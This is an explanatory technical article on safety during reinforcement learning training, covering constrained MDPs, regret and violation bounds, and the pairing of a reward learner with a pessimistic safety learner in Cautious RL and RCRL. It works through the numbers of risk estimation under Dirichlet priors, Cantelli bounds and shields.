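# Safety guarantees during reinforcement learning: pairing an optimistic reward learner with a pessimistic safety learner

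## Why safety during training is a separate requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes the result, and receives a numerical score called the reward. It adjusts its later choices to collect as much reward as it can, without being shown examples of correct behaviour. Researchers have applied the method to Go, backgammon, robot control, energy storage and autonomous driving.

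Some safe reinforcement learning methods are designed to produce an agent that behaves safely once training is over. Others are designed to limit the harm the agent does during training, before it has learned which actions are dangerous. Many methods of the second kind use one component to learn to maximise reward and another to estimate danger and block or replace risky actions.

### States, actions and the Q-learning rule

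The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves it to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and returns a reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The value of a policy is the reward it brings in expectation, with later rewards counting for less:

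V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting from state s,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

The agent does not know P, so it cannot calculate the optimal policy directly. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, gets round this by keeping a table with one number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The number estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally ever after. Following each step, the agent corrects the entry that it has just used:

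Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ in the new state and μ, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 5, γ is 0.9 and μ is 0.5. The step turned out to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 more than the estimate, and the new entry is 2 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.75.

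The rule uses the best next action, whichever action the agent goes on to take. This makes Q-learning "off-policy", meaning that it learns the values of the optimal policy from data that some other policy collected. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) relies on this property when it lets a second component interfere with the Q-learner's choices, since the interference does not change the values the table converges to. However, the table converges only for state-action pairs that the agent keeps visiting, and an action that the second component never permits keeps its starting value.

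### What convergence theory leaves out

With a finite number of states and actions, and under mild conditions on the learning rate, the Q-table converges to the true optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) points out that many standard methods make this assumption about exploration, and that theorists often also assume ergodicity. The convergence guarantee covers the end result of learning but not the harm done along the way. Taken literally, the exploration assumption requires the agent to keep repeating even the most harmful action available to it.

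An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy, so that it can eventually recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complained that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practical problems. The assumption shapes the algorithms, because an agent that can always get back can explore by heading for the states it has visited least. The R-MAX algorithm, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that it does not yet know well. An agent following such a rule would be strongly drawn to a cliff edge it had not visited. A robot helicopter cannot recover from a crash on its own, and Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before they had explored a reasonable amount.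 *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same point in terms of Markov chains. A single absorbing state, which the agent can enter but not leave, means that not every state is reachable from every other, and work on safe reinforcement learning often deals with such "fatal states".

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved how dangerous exploration can be without ergodicity. They considered agents whose performance must approach the optimum in every computable environment, a far wider class than finite decision processes. Such an agent can never permanently rule out an untried course of action, so it has to try everything infinitely often. As a result, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent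 ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer even destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, that is a large loss of ability. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever.

The result does not specify when the ruin occurs, and it covers only agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, so it does not apply to an agent with reliable knowledge of its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues also point out a flaw in the standard of optimality, which compares the agent's prospects with the best available from its present position. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, even the best policy does just as poorly from there, so the agent counts as optimal.

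### Where safety after training is enough

When Hasanbeig and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020, most safe-learning methods reduced the risk that the trained agent would violate a safety requirement but gave no assurance about safety during exploration. That is adequate for many purposes. In a game or a virtual environment, a crash only means restarting. Engineers with an accurate simulator can let the agent fail there any number of times and deploy only the finished policy. But restarting must have no serious consequences, and the simulator must represent the dangers correctly. If it misrepresents one, the agent will first encounter that danger in the real world.

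For expensive autonomous platforms and robots that work close to people, harm during training matters as much as harm after deployment. Harm also includes getting stuck without breaking anything, which is why the skier in Moldovan and Abbeel's example avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. Some agents keep learning while in use and never reach a finished policy, so safety can't wait until training ends. Similarly, when a language model trains with access to live computer networks, any effects it has on other people's systems are real.

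A safe final policy also does not show which actions are safe during training. Hasanbeig and colleagues observe that the manoeuvres a trained helicopter pilot performs may be dangerous for a novice to attempt. The novice starts by lifting off slightly and landing again, then gradually attempts harder manoeuvres. The set of acceptable actions therefore depends on what the learner knows at the time, so a list drawn up for the trained agent is unsuitable during training.

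### Constrained decision problems and regret

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, gives safety a separate account. Learning proceeds in episodes, numbered 1 to K, each lasting H steps. Every step yields a reward and also incurs a cost, and the task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, and d is the cost limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, and Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, write the constraint the other way up, as a "utility" that must stay above a threshold. With utilities between 0 and 1, a cost of one minus the utility turns their version into this one.

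A limit on total cost is more flexible than a limit on the cost of each step. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not a flat battery. The step-by-step requirement is a special case of the limit on total cost, in which every unsafe state-action pair has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero.

The limit applies to expected cost, so a policy with an expected cost of 9 satisfies a limit of 10 even if one run in fifty costs 60. Theorists call an episode safe if the policy used in it has an expected cost within the limit.

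Regret measures the price of learning. It is the total reward lost compared with always using the best safe policy π*:

Regret(K) = Σ [ V_r(π*) − V_r(πₖ) ], summed over episodes k = 1 to K.

If regret grows in proportion to K, the average loss per episode stays the same. If it grows like √K, the average loss shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants, 10,000 episodes then bring a total loss of 100, or 0.01 per episode. Growth slower than K is called "sublinear". Low regret is not evidence of safety, because a policy that breaks the cost limit can earn more than π*, and its episodes then reduce the total regret. In simulations by Müller and colleagues in 2024, an unsafe learner could have negative regret for this reason.

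So the theory needs a separate measure of violation. For a single episode, this is the amount, if any, by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, max(0, V_c(πₖ) − d). When safety is defined by states rather than costs, a violation is an entry into an unsafe state.

### What a guarantee can promise

Authors use "guarantee" for promises of very different strength. The table lists them roughly from strictest to weakest. "Risk" here means the probability of entering an unsafe state within a stated number of steps.

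| Guarantee | Formal content | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the risk of each decision | Risk within m steps stays below a set threshold for every action taken | Small risks add up over many decisions |
| Cost limit met in every episode | With probability at least 1 − δ, V_c(πₖ) ≤ d for all K episodes | Single costly runs; failure of the whole guarantee with probability δ |
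| Bounded total violation | Σ max(0, V_c(πₖ) − d) ≤ C, however large K becomes | Violations up to the constant C, usually early on |
| Sublinear total violation | The same sum grows like K^α, with α below 1 | Violations without end, at a falling average rate |
| Safety in the limit | The final or average policy meets the limit | Any amount of harm during training |

The guarantee in the first row is listed first because it is the most fine-grained, but a loose threshold can make it weaker than those in the rows below. For example, if each of 100 decisions carries an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. The guarantee's strength also depends heavily on whether the bound holds for the true risk or only for the agent's estimate of it. Mitta and colleagues describe their bound as approximate.

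Moldovan and Abbeel use a small counterexample to show another difficulty with judging decisions one at a time. A safe policy and an unsafe policy both take the same action in the same state, but they differ in what the agent does afterwards. They conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of individual states or actions. Accordingly, they define a policy as safe at level δ if an agent following it, when recalled at a random moment, can return to its home state with probability at least δ.

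The third and fourth rows add up only the excesses, to prevent cancellation between episodes above and below the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a learner alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 14 and one with an expected cost of 6. If these count as plus 4 and minus 4, the total violation returns to zero after every second episode, even though half of the episodes are unsafe. If only the excesses count, the total grows linearly, by 4 every two episodes, and reaches 2,000 after 1,000 episodes.

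Primal-dual methods, a widely used family of algorithms, can behave this way in practice. They penalise cost, raising the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. The policies can then swing around the optimum, so that their average converges while the individual policies do not. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) declined to call such behaviour safe, which seems right, since driving carefully today does not undo yesterday's collision. The 2024 simulations used a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint, while a version with an added damping term settled down. In 2025 Kitamura and colleagues proved the stronger property in the second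 row for problems with very large state spaces, provided the agent knows one strictly safe policy at the outset. Meeting the limit in every episode rules out harmful cancellation, but ruling out harmful cancellation does not guarantee that every episode meets the limit.

A sublinear bound on the sum of excesses can still be a weak guarantee. If the sum over K episodes grows like K^α, with α < 1, then at most order K^α/ε episodes exceed the limit by ε or more, so the fraction of such episodes tends to zero. Müller and colleagues proved an exponent of 0.93 for their damped method in 2024. At that rate, halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for an exponent of one half. They saw faster progress in simulation than their theorem requires, but no such rate is enough when a single violation is fatal. For catastrophic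 risk, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for regret that shrinks as training gets longer, whereas the usual theory allows regret to grow slowly.

### Why every guarantee rests on prior knowledge

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, A and B. In one possible world A is fatal and B is harmless, and in the other the reverse is true. The agent cannot find out which world it is in before acting. Whatever its algorithm, it picks A with some probability p, so it dies with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50 per cent or more. If there are ten actions and only one is harmless, the same reasoning gives a risk of at least 90 per cent in some world. Better statistics cannot reduce this risk, because the agent has no data before its first action.

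Moldovan and Abbeel describe a version of the puzzle in which an agent can walk from its start to a second state. There is certainly a way home from that state, but it goes through a different exit in each of two equally likely worlds. The trip is unsafe even though the agent knows that a safe return exists, because it doesn't know which exit to take. Müller and colleagues state the general conclusion that, without further assumptions, no agent can explore an unknown CMDP without violating constraints.

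An agent can protect itself by doing nothing only if it knows that doing nothing is safe, which is a strong assumption. A policy known to be safe before learning starts is called a baseline policy, and it usually earns poor reward. Kitamura and colleagues assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a definite margin, called the safety gap or Slater gap. Müller and colleagues assume only that such a policy exists, not that the agent knows it. That is enough for their mathematics, but the agent has no known safe policy to follow in the first episode, so their method permits violations.

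Other methods rely on different knowledge. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the agent a rough prior model of its own movements and let it observe which nearby states are unsafe. In the two-action puzzle, the agent would have a sensor that shows where the fatal outcome lies and some idea of which action leads there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a statistical model to judge state-action pairs and restricts the agent to those known to satisfy the safety constraint. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) relies directly on an assumption of continuity, without the statistical model. Such assumptions can fail just where they matter. Mitta and colleagues object to one earlier method because neighbouring states need not be equally safe, as at the edge of a cliff.

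The agent can also ask a mentor who knows what to do, as in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). Each round's payoff is the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe, and the payoffs are multiplied, so a single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero. The paper shows that, in general, any algorithm either consults the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent's regret and its rate of asking can both fall towards zero. The 2025 work on irreversible dynamics describes a simple way to do this. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when the present state resembles one it has already asked about, and asks the mentor otherwise. Relying on resemblance is itself an assumption about the world, so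 the agent still needs such an assumption even when it has a mentor.

### Two meanings of "optimistic"

The literature on paired learners uses "optimistic" in two ways. Hasanbeig and colleagues call their two components the optimistic and the pessimistic learner. Their optimistic learner is plain Q-learning, which maximizes reward without accounting for danger and adds no bonus for uncertainty to its estimates.

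In the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), an optimistic agent takes its best guess at a policy's reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which draws it towards what it has not tried. When the states and actions can be listed in a table, the bonus typically shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, so after a hundred visits it is a tenth of what it was after one. Kitamura and colleagues combine this optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of safety. The agent considers only policies that meet the safety limit even after a margin for uncertainty is counted against them, and chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward.

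Müller and colleagues add an optimism bonus to the constraint as well as to the reward, so their agent treats an untested policy as safer than the data suggest. If that optimism is misplaced, the agent exceeds the cost limit, whereas misplaced optimism about reward only wastes an episode.

The reward learner learns to maximise reward, while the safety learner estimates danger and restricts or replaces the reward learner's actions. The state-action pairs that the safety learner currently allows form the safe padding, which grows as it learns. A shield, or safety filter, blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agent executes them, and it may or may not learn. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" describe only estimates here. An optimistic estimate is adjusted in the favourable direction by the amount of uncertainty, and a pessimistic one is adjusted by the same amount in the unfavourable direction,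 so that the truth is probably no worse than the estimate. A reward learner may use optimistic estimates, but plain Q-learning does not.

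## How the safety learner estimates the risk of an action

To estimate the risk of an action, a safety learner needs to identify nearby unsafe states and estimate how likely the action is to lead to one of them. In Cautious RL, which Hasanbeig and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agent locates unsafe states with sensors and estimates the probabilities by counting the results of its own moves. Mitta and colleagues extended the algorithm in 2023 as Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL). Their agent also estimates the uncertainty in its probabilities and adds a margin for it to the risk.

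### Observation radius and transition counts

An agent running Cautious RL can read the labels of all states within its observation radius r, measured in moves along the shortest route. In the grid experiment, the radius was two cells. Which states are unsafe depends on the task, which Hasanbeig and colleagues write as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "eventually reach the target and never enter a red cell". They convert the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress on the task. A state is unsafe if entering it would leave the automaton unable ever to complete the task. In the grid, the unsafe states are the red cells.

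The labels show where the danger is, but not where an action will take the agent. For that, the agent relies at first on its rough prior model of its own movements, P(s, a, s′). In the grid experiment, the prior model predicted that every move would succeed. In fact the floor was slippery, and with probability 15 per cent the agent ended up in a random cell of its neighbourhood. The agent corrects its model by counting:

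P(s, a, s′) = ψ(s, a, s′) / Ψ(s, a),

where ψ is the number of times action a has led from s to s′, and Ψ is the total for all next states. To avoid dividing by zero, Ψ starts at 1. The first observed transition therefore gets a count of 2, so that its estimated probability comes out as 2/2 = 1. That extra count is permanent. If the first move from a cell succeeds and the second one slips, the estimates are 2/3 and 1/3 instead of one half each.

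These are point estimates with no allowance for small samples. Suppose the random moves fall evenly on five cells, so that the chance of slipping into one particular cell is 3 per cent. The agent has a 74 per cent chance of making ten moves without slipping into that cell. Until it does, the formula gives that slip a probability of zero, just as the overconfident prior model did. Any caution in the method must come from how it uses these probabilities.

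### Working backwards over H steps

The safety learner looks ahead over a horizon of H steps. It first gives every visible safe cell the value 1 and everything else the value 0, and then works backwards through the safe cells:

u_H(x) = 1 if x is visible and safe, otherwise 0;

u_k(x) = min over actions a of Σ P(x, a, x′) · u_{k+1}(x′), for k = H − 1, …, 0.

Each update asks how likely the agent is to remain safe if it takes the worst available action now and continues to act as badly as possible. After H updates, u₀(x) is the lowest probability of staying among the visible safe cells for H steps from x. The estimated risk of taking action a in the present state s is then

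U_H(s, a) = 1 − Σ P(s, a, s′) · u₀(s′).

An action is acceptable in principle if U_H is below the critical probability, a threshold the designer sets beforehand. The state-action pairs currently allowed form the safe padding, which therefore changes as the counts change. The safe padding also grows as the agent becomes familiar with a state, because the agent shortens H and admits more actions.

The last formula adds a step, so the calculation covers H + 1 moves. Because H starts out equal to the observation radius, the calculation initially reaches one move further than the agent can see. The equations also give the value 0 to cells outside the visible area. Read literally, they treat leaving that area as a violation, and the worst continuation will leave it whenever possible. A step across open, harmless ground could then receive a risk close to 1. A working program would have to stop one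 step earlier or give unseen cells a different value, but the published equations specify neither change.

### Dirichlet beliefs

RCRL replaces the single estimate of each transition probability with a distribution over its possible values. For every state-action pair, the agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a positive weight αⱼ to each possible next state j. If α₀ is the sum of the weights, the agent's belief about the transition probability pⱼ has

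mean αⱼ / α₀ and variance αⱼ (α₀ − αⱼ) / [α₀² (α₀ + 1)].

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher value for one next state means lower values for the others. The covariance of pⱼ and pₖ is therefore negative, −αⱼαₖ / [α₀² (α₀ + 1)].

The agent updates this distribution by adding 1 to αⱼ each time it moves to state j. The starting weights, called the prior, therefore act like observations made before training. With five possible next states and starting weights of 1 each, every state has a mean probability of 1/5. After one move, the state the agent reached has 2/6 and the other four have 1/6 each. *EUBRL (2025)* proves that the total variance of such a belief after n visits shrinks at least as fast as 1/n and at most as fast as 1/n². At the slower rate, halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many visits.

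The estimate also depends on which next states the designer treats as possible, so even a prior that looks uninformative can contain important knowledge about the environment. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) points out that when there are many possible next states, equal starting weights can leave too much probability on outcomes the agent has never observed. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 1 to every cell in a grid of 400, and the agent then makes 100 moves that all end in the same cell. The mean probability for that cell is only 101/500, or about 20 per cent. If the designer knows that the agent can reach only five cells and gives a weight of 1 to each of those alone, the same 100 moves give 101/105, or about 96 per cent.

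From the mean probabilities, written p̄, the agent calculates the m-step risk by another backward recursion:

R₀(x) = 1 if x is observed and unsafe, otherwise 0;

Rₙ₊₁(x, a) = Σ p̄(x, a, x′) · Rₙ(x′);

Rₙ(x) = min over actions a of Rₙ(x, a).

An unsafe state keeps a risk of 1 throughout. Mitta and colleagues note that a designer can replace the 1 or 0 in the first line with a probability if the sensors are unreliable. Unseen cells count as safe here, whereas Cautious RL gives them the same value as unsafe ones. RCRL therefore requires that m not exceed the distance the agent can see. With a longer horizon, the calculation could include dangers outside the agent's view and count them as safe.

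### The most dangerous and the safest continuation

Cautious RL and RCRL both estimate risk by taking a minimum over what the agent might do next. Cautious RL takes the lowest probability of staying safe, which corresponds to the most dangerous continuation, while RCRL takes the lowest probability of harm, which corresponds to the safest.

Suppose the agent is considering a move to a cell at the edge of a pit, and the move is certain to succeed. From the edge, an action towards the pit enters it with probability 0.96, and an action away from it slips in with probability 0.01. Over the next two moves, Cautious RL estimates the risk of going to the edge as 0.96, because the agent might then move towards the pit. RCRL estimates it as 0.01, because the agent can move away instead.

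The pessimistic assumption covers anything the reward learner might choose later, so U_H is an upper limit on the true risk over the horizon if the transition probabilities are right. However, almost any position near a hazard gets a high risk estimate, even if the agent can easily retreat from it. A low threshold would then keep the agent away from every narrow passage. In their grid experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues set the critical probability at 0.82 and advised a more conservative setting for unknown environments.

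Mitta and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of a novice helicopter pilot, who takes a limited risk and then acts as safely as possible until comfortable again. The assumption also removes a circularity in which the risk of an action depends on what the agent does next, which in turn depends on its estimates of risk. Fixing those later actions in advance lets the agent calculate the risk without first predicting its own choices.

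However, an RCRL agent may keep taking risky actions as long as it finds each one acceptable, while the safety learner estimates the risk of each action as if it were the last risky one. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, the estimate is therefore the lowest risk the agent could achieve, and the agent's actual behaviour may be more dangerous.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a shield that also assumes the safest continuation. The shield has no memory, so it ignores the risk the agent took before reaching its present state. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. The shield was meant to keep the risk within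 its horizon to 5 per cent. With horizons of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, none were, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In RCRL, an agent that sees only two or three steps ahead can't use a longer horizon to avoid distant dangers, because the horizon cannot exceed the observation boundary.

A shield can track accumulated risk by carrying a budget from one step to the next, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The budget starts as the total permitted probability of a safety violation, say 5 per cent. If the first action has a 2 per cent chance of causing an immediate violation, the budget for the remaining steps in the other 98 per cent of cases is about 3.1 per cent, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031 is about 0.05. The shield accepts a choice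 only if the expected budget it requires, under the worst plausible transition probabilities, is no more than the agent has left.

### From uncertainty to an upper bound

The mean risk does not show how much evidence it is based on. An action the agent has tried 1,000 times can have the same mean risk as one it has never tried, although the untried action is a much greater gamble. RCRL therefore also estimates the variance of its belief about the risk.

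Once the agent has fixed the later actions, the m-step risk is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, formed by multiplying probabilities along each dangerous path and adding the results. Mitta and colleagues approximate this polynomial by a straight-line function near the mean probabilities. The slope with respect to each probability shows how strongly the risk responds to a small error in it. The approximate variance is

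V = Σ over pairs (x, b) of Σ over next states j, k of gⱼ · gₖ · Cov(pⱼ, pₖ),

where gⱼ and gₖ are the slopes for the transitions from state x under action b. Terms that combine different state-action pairs disappear because the agent's beliefs about them are independent.

For a single step, the risk is linear in the transition probabilities, so the approximation gives the exact variance. Over several steps, it drops terms and may understate the uncertainty. For example, if the agent can reach danger only through two unlucky moves from different cells, the risk is the product of their probabilities. Under a flat prior over five cells, each probability has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0267, so the risk has a mean of 0.04. The approximation gives the risk a variance of 0.0021, but the exact value is 0.0028. The approximation therefore misses a quarter of the variance at the start of learning,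 when the agent most needs the safety margin.

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a recursion whose solution, under the paper's assumptions, equals the variance of a policy's value. Risk can be written as a value by giving a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, so a safety learner could in principle use the same recursion to calculate the variance of its risk estimate. The paper also shows that an older recursion never underestimates the variance of a policy's value. An overestimate would make a safety learner more cautious.

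RCRL combines the mean and the variance by means of Cantelli's inequality. For any random quantity X with mean M and variance V, whatever the shape of its distribution,

Pr(X ≤ M + λ) ≥ 1 − V / (V + λ²), for every λ > 0.

Setting the right-hand side equal to the required confidence C and solving for λ gives λ = √V · √(C / (1 − C)). The safety learner therefore reports the risk as

Φ = M + √V · √(C / (1 − C)).

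The margin is one standard deviation at C = 0.5, three at C = 0.9 and almost ten at C = 0.99. RCRL starts with a high C and lowers it as the agent becomes familiar with a state, so the reported risk moves towards the mean.

### A worked example with three priors

Suppose an action can lead to five cells, one of them unsafe, and the agent intends to move to one of the safe cells. The horizon is one step and C is 0.9, so the margin is three standard deviations. Mitta and colleagues used three priors in their grid experiments. The uninformative prior gives all five cells a weight of 1. The weak prior gives the intended cell a weight of 12 and the strong prior gives it a weight of 96, and both give the other four cells a weight of 1 each.

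With the uninformative prior, the weights add up to 5, so the mean risk is 1/5 = 0.20. The variance is 1 × 4 / (25 × 6) = 0.0267, and the standard deviation is 0.163. The reported risk is 0.20 + 3 × 0.163, or about 0.69. The same calculation for each prior gives the following figures, with the 90th percentile of the agent's belief in the last column for comparison.

| Prior | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Cantelli bound | Exact 90 per cent level |
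|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative (all weights 1) | 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Weak (12 against 1) | 0.0625 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Strong (96 against 1) | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Across the three priors, the bound varies by a factor of about 17 before the agent acts. The difference comes partly from the mean and partly from the uncertainty, since larger weights act as more observations. With a limit of 5 per cent, the agent could take this action immediately under the strong prior but not under the other two.

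Cantelli's inequality makes the bounds looser than necessary because it has to hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. The one-step belief has a known shape, so the agent could calculate the exact level instead. For longer horizons, the exact distribution is harder to obtain.

Evidence can overcome an uninformative prior, but slowly. At a constant C of 0.9, the agent would need 75 consecutive safe moves to bring the bound from 0.69 to below 0.05, but it cannot make those moves if the safety learner blocks the action.

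### What the convergence theorem requires

Mitta and colleagues prove that their estimates eventually become accurate. If R is the true risk, R̄ the estimated mean and V̄ the approximate variance, then

(R̄ − R) / √V̄ → N(0, 1) in distribution.

With enough data, the difference between the estimated risk and the true risk follows a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation the agent has calculated. The true risk still assumes that, after each action, the agent takes the actions it currently believes to be safest.

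The proof starts from the fact that observed frequencies have approximately normal errors in large samples. A smooth function of those frequencies, such as the risk polynomial, also has approximately normal errors. The prior's weights stay fixed while the counts grow, so the prior's influence vanishes. The proof excludes cases in which the true risk is exactly 0 or 1, where there is no random error. It also treats the polynomial as fixed, although the polynomial can change if the safest later action changes as the agent learns.

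The theorem makes the usual assumption that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, and the appendix uses the same number of independent observations for every pair. A safety learner is meant to prevent this kind of exploration. Under the uninformative prior, the mean risk in the example is 0.20. Lowering C removes the margin but doesn't change the mean, so any risk limit below 0.20 keeps the action blocked as long as the agent has an acceptable alternative.

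If no action is acceptable, RCRL chooses among those with the lowest mean risk. Suppose all actions start with a mean risk of 1/5. One safe move reduces the chosen action's mean risk to 1/6, and the agent then prefers it to all the untried ones. Mitta and colleagues saw an agent in this position choose "stay" repeatedly. They accept that a safe learner may never explore the whole environment. This is reasonable, but it means their theorem does not apply to the actions the agent avoids.

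The theorem's failure matters less for an action that the agent takes often, because the observed one-step frequencies for that action still approach the true ones, however rarely the agent tries anything else. The estimate of multi-step risk is less reliable, since it also depends on retreats that the agent may hardly ever have tried.

Brorholt and colleagues had the same problem in 2026. Their shield estimates transition probabilities during training, and its cautious version cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one about which it has too little data. They therefore let the agent take a random action on 5 per cent of steps, even one the shield forbids. This restores some of the exploration needed for convergence, but removes the shield's protection on those steps.

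Cautious RL has a similar limitation. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim only asymptotic guarantees and do not prove a limit on how many unsafe states the agent enters before convergence.

### Confidence in a belief and confidence about the world

When RCRL reports a risk of at most 0.04 with 90 per cent confidence, the 90 per cent refers to the agent's own belief. Cantelli's inequality holds for any mean and variance, but it doesn't guarantee that the values put into it are accurate for the environment. Those values may be slightly wrong because of the approximations, or very wrong because of the prior.

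Suppose a designer uses the strong prior, but the true probability of slipping into the unsafe cell is 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. The agent's bound starts at 4 per cent. If the agent keeps C at 0.9 and its observations match the true frequencies, the bound reaches 10 per cent only after about 85 visits. By then, the agent will have entered the unsafe cell eight or nine times. A prior that overstates the danger reduces the agent's reward instead.

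The results of Mitta and colleagues support the claim that the agent keeps its own approximate estimate of each decision's risk within a limit, provided at least one action meets that limit. Their convergence theorem does not bound the number of violations during training. This is weaker than the claim, in the version of the paper published in March 2024, that violations are "bounded at any point during learning".

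A confidence statement about the environment itself does not require a prior over its probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give lower and upper limits for a probability based on the number of trials and how often the event occurred. Whatever the true probability is, the interval contains it in at least the stated proportion of repeated experiments. If an agent makes 59 moves and none enters the unsafe cell, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval is just under 5 per cent. With no data, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

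A safety guarantee for the whole environment requires all the intervals to be right at once, which takes more data. In a grid with 400 cells, five actions and five possible next cells, there are 10,000 transition probabilities. To be 95 per cent confident that all their intervals are right, the designer can allow each interval an error probability of only 0.000005. For an event that never occurs in the trials, lowering the upper limit to 5 per cent then takes 252 trials of each action in each cell, or about half a million trials in all.

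Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy their shield permits meets the safety requirement. They compared it with a shield built on maximum-likelihood estimates, the kind of point estimate that Cautious RL uses. The maximum-likelihood shield often missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples. The interval-based shield met it wherever they could construct one, but with too little data in one version of Pacman, the intervals were too wide to do so. The experiments used only three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes per configuration, so the theorem is stronger evidence for the method than the measured success rates.

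This approach needs data for every action in every state before the shielded agent starts to learn, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take it from a simulator. Collecting it in the real environment would mean trying the dangerous actions there. Counting alone also can't prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer must know which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

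## How the two learners jointly choose an action

At each step in both Cautious RL and RCRL, the safety learner calculates the risk of each action in the current state and passes a set of permitted actions to the reward learner. The reward learner picks one of them, mainly by its Q-value, and the agent carries it out. The safety learner then adds the resulting transition to its transition counts, and the reward learner uses the same transition to correct the Q-value of the action taken.

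Each learner therefore limits what the other can learn. The agent collects evidence about an action's risk only when the reward learner picks that action, and about its reward only when the safety learner permits it.

### Turning a temporal-logic task into a reward

In Cautious RL, the automaton that identifies unsafe states also supplies the reward. In the Pacman experiment by Hasanbeig and colleagues, for example, the task is to collect two pieces of food in either order without being caught by a ghost. The best move from a position depends on which food Pacman has already collected, so the reward learner keeps a separate Q-value for each combination of position and automaton state. A successful run must repeatedly visit certain groups of automaton states, called accepting sets. The agent receives a fixed positive reward, r_p, when it enters an accepting set that is still on a list of sets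 to visit, and zero otherwise. Each visit removes that set from the list, and the list resets once every set has been visited, so the agent cannot keep collecting reward by revisiting a single set. If the automaton reaches a state from which it can never complete the task, the episode ends and the agent loses all later rewards.

The safety learner's counts depend only on position and action, so what the agent learns about a slippery cell before collecting the first piece of food still applies afterwards. However, it has to learn separate Q-values for the next stage. RCRL uses an ordinary reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal, instead of the automaton.

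### The selection rule in Cautious RL

The safety learner in Cautious RL first discards every action whose estimated risk U_H(s, a) is at or above the critical probability. It sorts the remaining actions from the lowest risk to the highest and passes on only the first κ of them. From this shortlist, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − r_p · U_H(s, a).

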